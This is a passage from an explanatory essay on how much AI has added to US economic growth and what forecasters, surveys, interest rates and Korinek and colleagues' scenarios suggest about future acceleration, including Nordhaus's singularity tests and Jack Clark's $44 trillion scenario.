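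A rough calculation also suggests a smaller contribution. By Juniewicz's figures, computing infrastructure's share of American GDP was about 0.8 percentage points higher in early 2026 than its 2015 to 2022 average. If most of that rise took three years, it added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth before subtracting imports, or roughly a tenth of total growth. The contribution in 2025 was probably larger because spending was rising quickly. The highest estimates also include ordinary computers and software.

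Far less of the growth so far seems to come from using AI. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used it, according to Census Bureau data that Korinek and colleagues cite. These firms employed 32% of workers. But a firm that uses AI for one task counts as much as a firm that uses it for everything, so Korinek and colleagues start their model with three narrower quantities for mid-2026:

- AI can affect about 14% of the work people do, judging by how people use Anthropic's Claude models.
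- People use AI for about 10% of that work.
- AI makes them roughly 35% to 57% more productive when they do (0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms).

Multiplying these by labour's 60% share of income gives the total effect on TFP so far:

0.14 × 0.10 × (0.30 to 0.45) × 0.6 ≈ 0.25% to 0.4%

That is three to five months of normal TFP growth spread over several years, which is too small to detect in the national accounts. The 10% figure is also largely a judgement, so the true effect could easily be twice or half as large.

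Employment data are no clearer. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI.

### How soon would an acceleration show?

Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for American GDP differ greatly by 2030, but almost all the divergence comes after 2027. Until mid-2026, the scenarios are within a few tenths of a percent of one another. In the extreme scenario, GDP at the start of 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, and about half of that gap opens in the final year.

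Recent growth is therefore good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but it doesn't show which scenario we are in. In the modest scenario, growth reaches 2.4% a year by 2030, the same as the American average for 2021 to 2025. Korinek expects the next year or two to be more informative, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), although a recession or another shock could obscure the early signs. Until then, the share of work people do with AI and the time it saves them are probably better indicators than GDP, because they should change first.

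### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of acceleration in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If computers and software can replace other inputs easily enough for growth to accelerate, several quantities should start to change before it does.

| Quantity | Expected change before a singularity | Did Nordhaus find it? |
|---|---|---|
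| Share of spending on information goods | Rises as they get cheaper | No |
| Productivity growth | Rises | No |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises ever faster | No |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Yes, slowly |
| Information technology's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Yes, slowly |

The spending test checks whether information goods are escaping the Baumol effect. Nordhaus extrapolated the two trends that did point towards a singularity, found that they would take about a century to reach the necessary levels, and concluded that a singularity was not near.

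The productivity test is still not met, because TFP growth of 1.0% a year is about the postwar average. Capital's share has continued to rise. Workers at American businesses received about 54% of the income those businesses generated in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since official records began in 1947. (The 60% in Korinek and colleagues' model is a conventional figure for the whole economy.) But labour's share fell by only just over four points in the four decades after 1980, and economists have many explanations for that besides computers. In the extreme scenario, labour's share falls by 15 points by 2030, so a drop of several points in two or three years would be much stronger evidence.

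Of Nordhaus's tests, information technology's share of capital has probably changed most since he wrote, because spending on computing infrastructure has roughly doubled relative to GDP. His estimate of a century for this test now looks too long. However, companies are spending this money because they expect AI to replace or assist workers on a large scale, and they could be wrong.

The tests might also give little warning. They work best if machines replace workers gradually throughout the economy. If the last weak links hold growth back, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations, most of the tests could keep failing until shortly before the explosion.

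### What can interest rates reveal?

In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish propose looking at financial markets instead. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If many people expected this, lenders would demand higher interest rates. People who expected AI to kill everyone would also have little reason to save. Long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to go very well or very badly.

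Data from many countries support the argument, showing that real interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. This test is appealing because investors can lose a lot of money by being wrong, and someone who was sure of a boom could profit by betting that rates would rise.

Interest rates reveal small probabilities poorly, though. Suppose consumption will grow by either 2% or 30% a year for the next ten years, and a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If we ignore people's general preference for having things sooner, the interest rate on a safe ten-year bond would be:

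| Probability of 30% growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% |
| 25% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 8.4% |
| 100% | 30% |

The interest rate rises slowly at first because the bond pays the same whether or not the boom happens, and people value the money much more if it doesn't. Wachter and Wachter find an even weaker effect in their model of AI investment. Expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets rises by about three percentage points because the size and timing of the boom are so uncertain.

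Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2% above inflation in 2025. That rate is hard to reconcile with a widespread, confident belief that explosive growth was about to begin. It is compatible with investors seeing a 10% chance of it, because government borrowing and central bank policy can also move rates by a point. People who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. Bond yields also reflect only what investors believe, and few investors have special knowledge of AI research.

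### What forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues carried out the most detailed survey so far for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked economists, AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) about US economic growth. Respondents gave their overall forecasts, then said what they would expect if AI progressed rapidly by 2030.

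The table also includes Korinek and colleagues' scenarios and the results of a separate survey of American adults that they commissioned.

| Source | Date | Annual US growth, 2025–2029 | Annual US growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 economists | Oct 2025–Feb 2026 | 2.5% (3.3% with rapid AI progress) | 2.5% (3.5%) |
| 52 AI experts | Same | 2.5% (3.7%) | 3.0% (5.3%) |
| 38 superforecasters | Same | 2.5% (3.7%) | 2.5% (4.0%) |
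| 401 members of the public | Same | 2.4% (3.5%) | 2.8% (4.5%) |
| Government agencies, banks and other forecasters | 2025–2026 | 1.9% to 2.8% | 1.3% to 1.6% |
| Korinek and colleagues' scenarios | Sept 2026 | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% in the final year | |
| 10,980 American adults, converted by the same model | Aug 2026 | 5.3% in the final year | |

None of the four groups in Karger and colleagues' survey has a median forecast close to explosive growth, even with rapid AI progress. But the forecasters were very uncertain. With rapid progress, the typical economist gave a one in ten chance that growth in 2045–2049 would be above 7%, and the typical AI expert gave a one in ten chance that it would be above 9.3%.

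Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, perhaps because it took eight hours on average. Respondents also finished before most of the AI progress of 2026. They forecast growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049 but not for the years between, so a burst of very fast growth in the 2030s could fall entirely outside both periods. The rapid scenario describes what AI can do by 2030, so most of the first period would be over before those systems existed. The forecasts for 2045–2049 are therefore the better guide to what respondents think advanced AI would do, but they give little information about the path of output before then.

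More recent opinion seems similar. In another survey by the institute, roughly four in five respondents in every group expected few visible changes in the world by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The survey question wasn't about GDP, which could grow much faster without making the world look very different.

Published estimates vary far more than the survey medians. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range at 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year over the next decade. Near the bottom, Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 points a year to TFP growth in the near term. At the top, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner says growth could reach 30% a year or more.

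With its standard settings, the GATE model has output growing by 23% in 2027, but this is not a forecast, and Epoch AI considers it extremely unlikely.

### Why people who agree about AI disagree about growth

Tom Cunningham has argued that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by asking forecasters to assume the same capabilities. In their rapid scenario, by 2030 AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and at least as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. Robots can help in any home or factory, and AI systems can do years of research in days or months.

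Respondents still disagreed widely about growth. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement in long-run forecasts came from different views of AI's economic effects, rather than different expectations about AI itself. Differences within each group were also larger than those between groups, so the dispute is not simply between economists and technologists.

Economists who expected modest growth most often said firms would adopt AI slowly. Many compared it to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Others cited shortages of energy, chips and data centres, or pointed to trade wars, ageing populations and lower immigration. Some thought that if AI progressed rapidly, social unrest or large numbers of people leaving work could reduce growth.

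These are good reasons to doubt that growth would jump by 2030, but they are less convincing for the late 2040s, when firms would have had at least fifteen years to adopt machines that could do most jobs. Under the assumptions used earlier for Moll and Imas's forecast, with an elasticity of 0.5 and 2% annual growth from other sources, machines would need to take over only about a tenth of all tasks to keep growth at 3.5% for 15 years. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does about 30% of all tasks by 2030. The median economist must therefore expect people to keep most of the work, machines to remain scarce, or the boom to be over by the late 2040s.

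The surveys of the public suggest another explanation. When Karger and colleagues showed people past growth rates and asked for a forecast, the median answer for the next few years was 2.4%. Korinek and colleagues instead asked what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. They used their model to turn each person's answers into a growth rate, and the median was 5.3%.

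The two surveys are not fully comparable, since the second was at least six months later and covered growth in a single year. But people may expect AI to be very useful without working out what that implies for GDP. Someone who starts from past growth rates will tend to give a number close to them, while someone who starts from the tasks AI could do may forget the obstacles that have kept growth steady before.

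According to Coey, Jones and Tonetti's work suggests that AI might make output only 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. A technologist who expects much faster automation could accept all of such a model's equations and still reject its forecast.

### The $44 trillion scenario

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 meeting in Bangkok to expect "significant, rapid change". In *Import AI 477*, where he published the speech, he says we are already in the early stages of the singularity (Clark 2026). He means that AI is starting to work at the frontier of science, sometimes by itself, not that output is about to become infinite.

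According to EconoTimes, Clark argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under singularity-like conditions, a prospect he called outlandish. This matches the extreme scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of Korinek and colleagues' model.

| Scenario | US GDP in 2030 (2025 prices) | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | about $33.5 trillion | |
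| Modest | $34.1 trillion | +1.6% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | +8.3% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | +32.4% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require both self-improving AI and rapid adoption. Some economists who commented on a draft thought this scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data.

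The model may also underestimate growth. It leaves out advances in robotics, and in it faster research adds little to output by 2030 because physical tasks still limit output. More than one reviewer thought it underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model can't produce a singularity by design, so its results aren't evidence against one.

Clark's own expectations have been more moderate than the extreme scenario. In an earlier interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicted growth of 3% to 5% a year because the physical world is hard to change. In September 2026, he said AI would get "really, really good" but spread through the economy more slowly, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI could push growth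 to 10% or 15% a year, as Moll and Imas note.

Both men have a commercial interest in such forecasts, because investors will pay more for shares in an AI company if they expect AI to transform the economy. So do the 27 AI industry professionals in Karger and colleagues' survey, and Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment fund that bets on AI. Anthropic also published Korinek and colleagues' model and supplied some of its data. These interests are a reason to check the forecasts against independent ones, but they don't fully explain the forecasts. Predicting that nearly one in five cognitive workers could be unemployed doesn't obviously help to promote a product, and it could encourage governments to regulate AI more strictly.

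Economists with no such interest also take the possibility of a transformation seriously. In July 2026, Acemoglu, Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz were among more than 200 people who signed an open letter urging governments to prioritise research on the effects of an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" and to prepare for it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Acemoglu's signature is compatible with his very low productivity estimate, because that estimate covers only the near term and the tasks he thinks firms can realistically automate.
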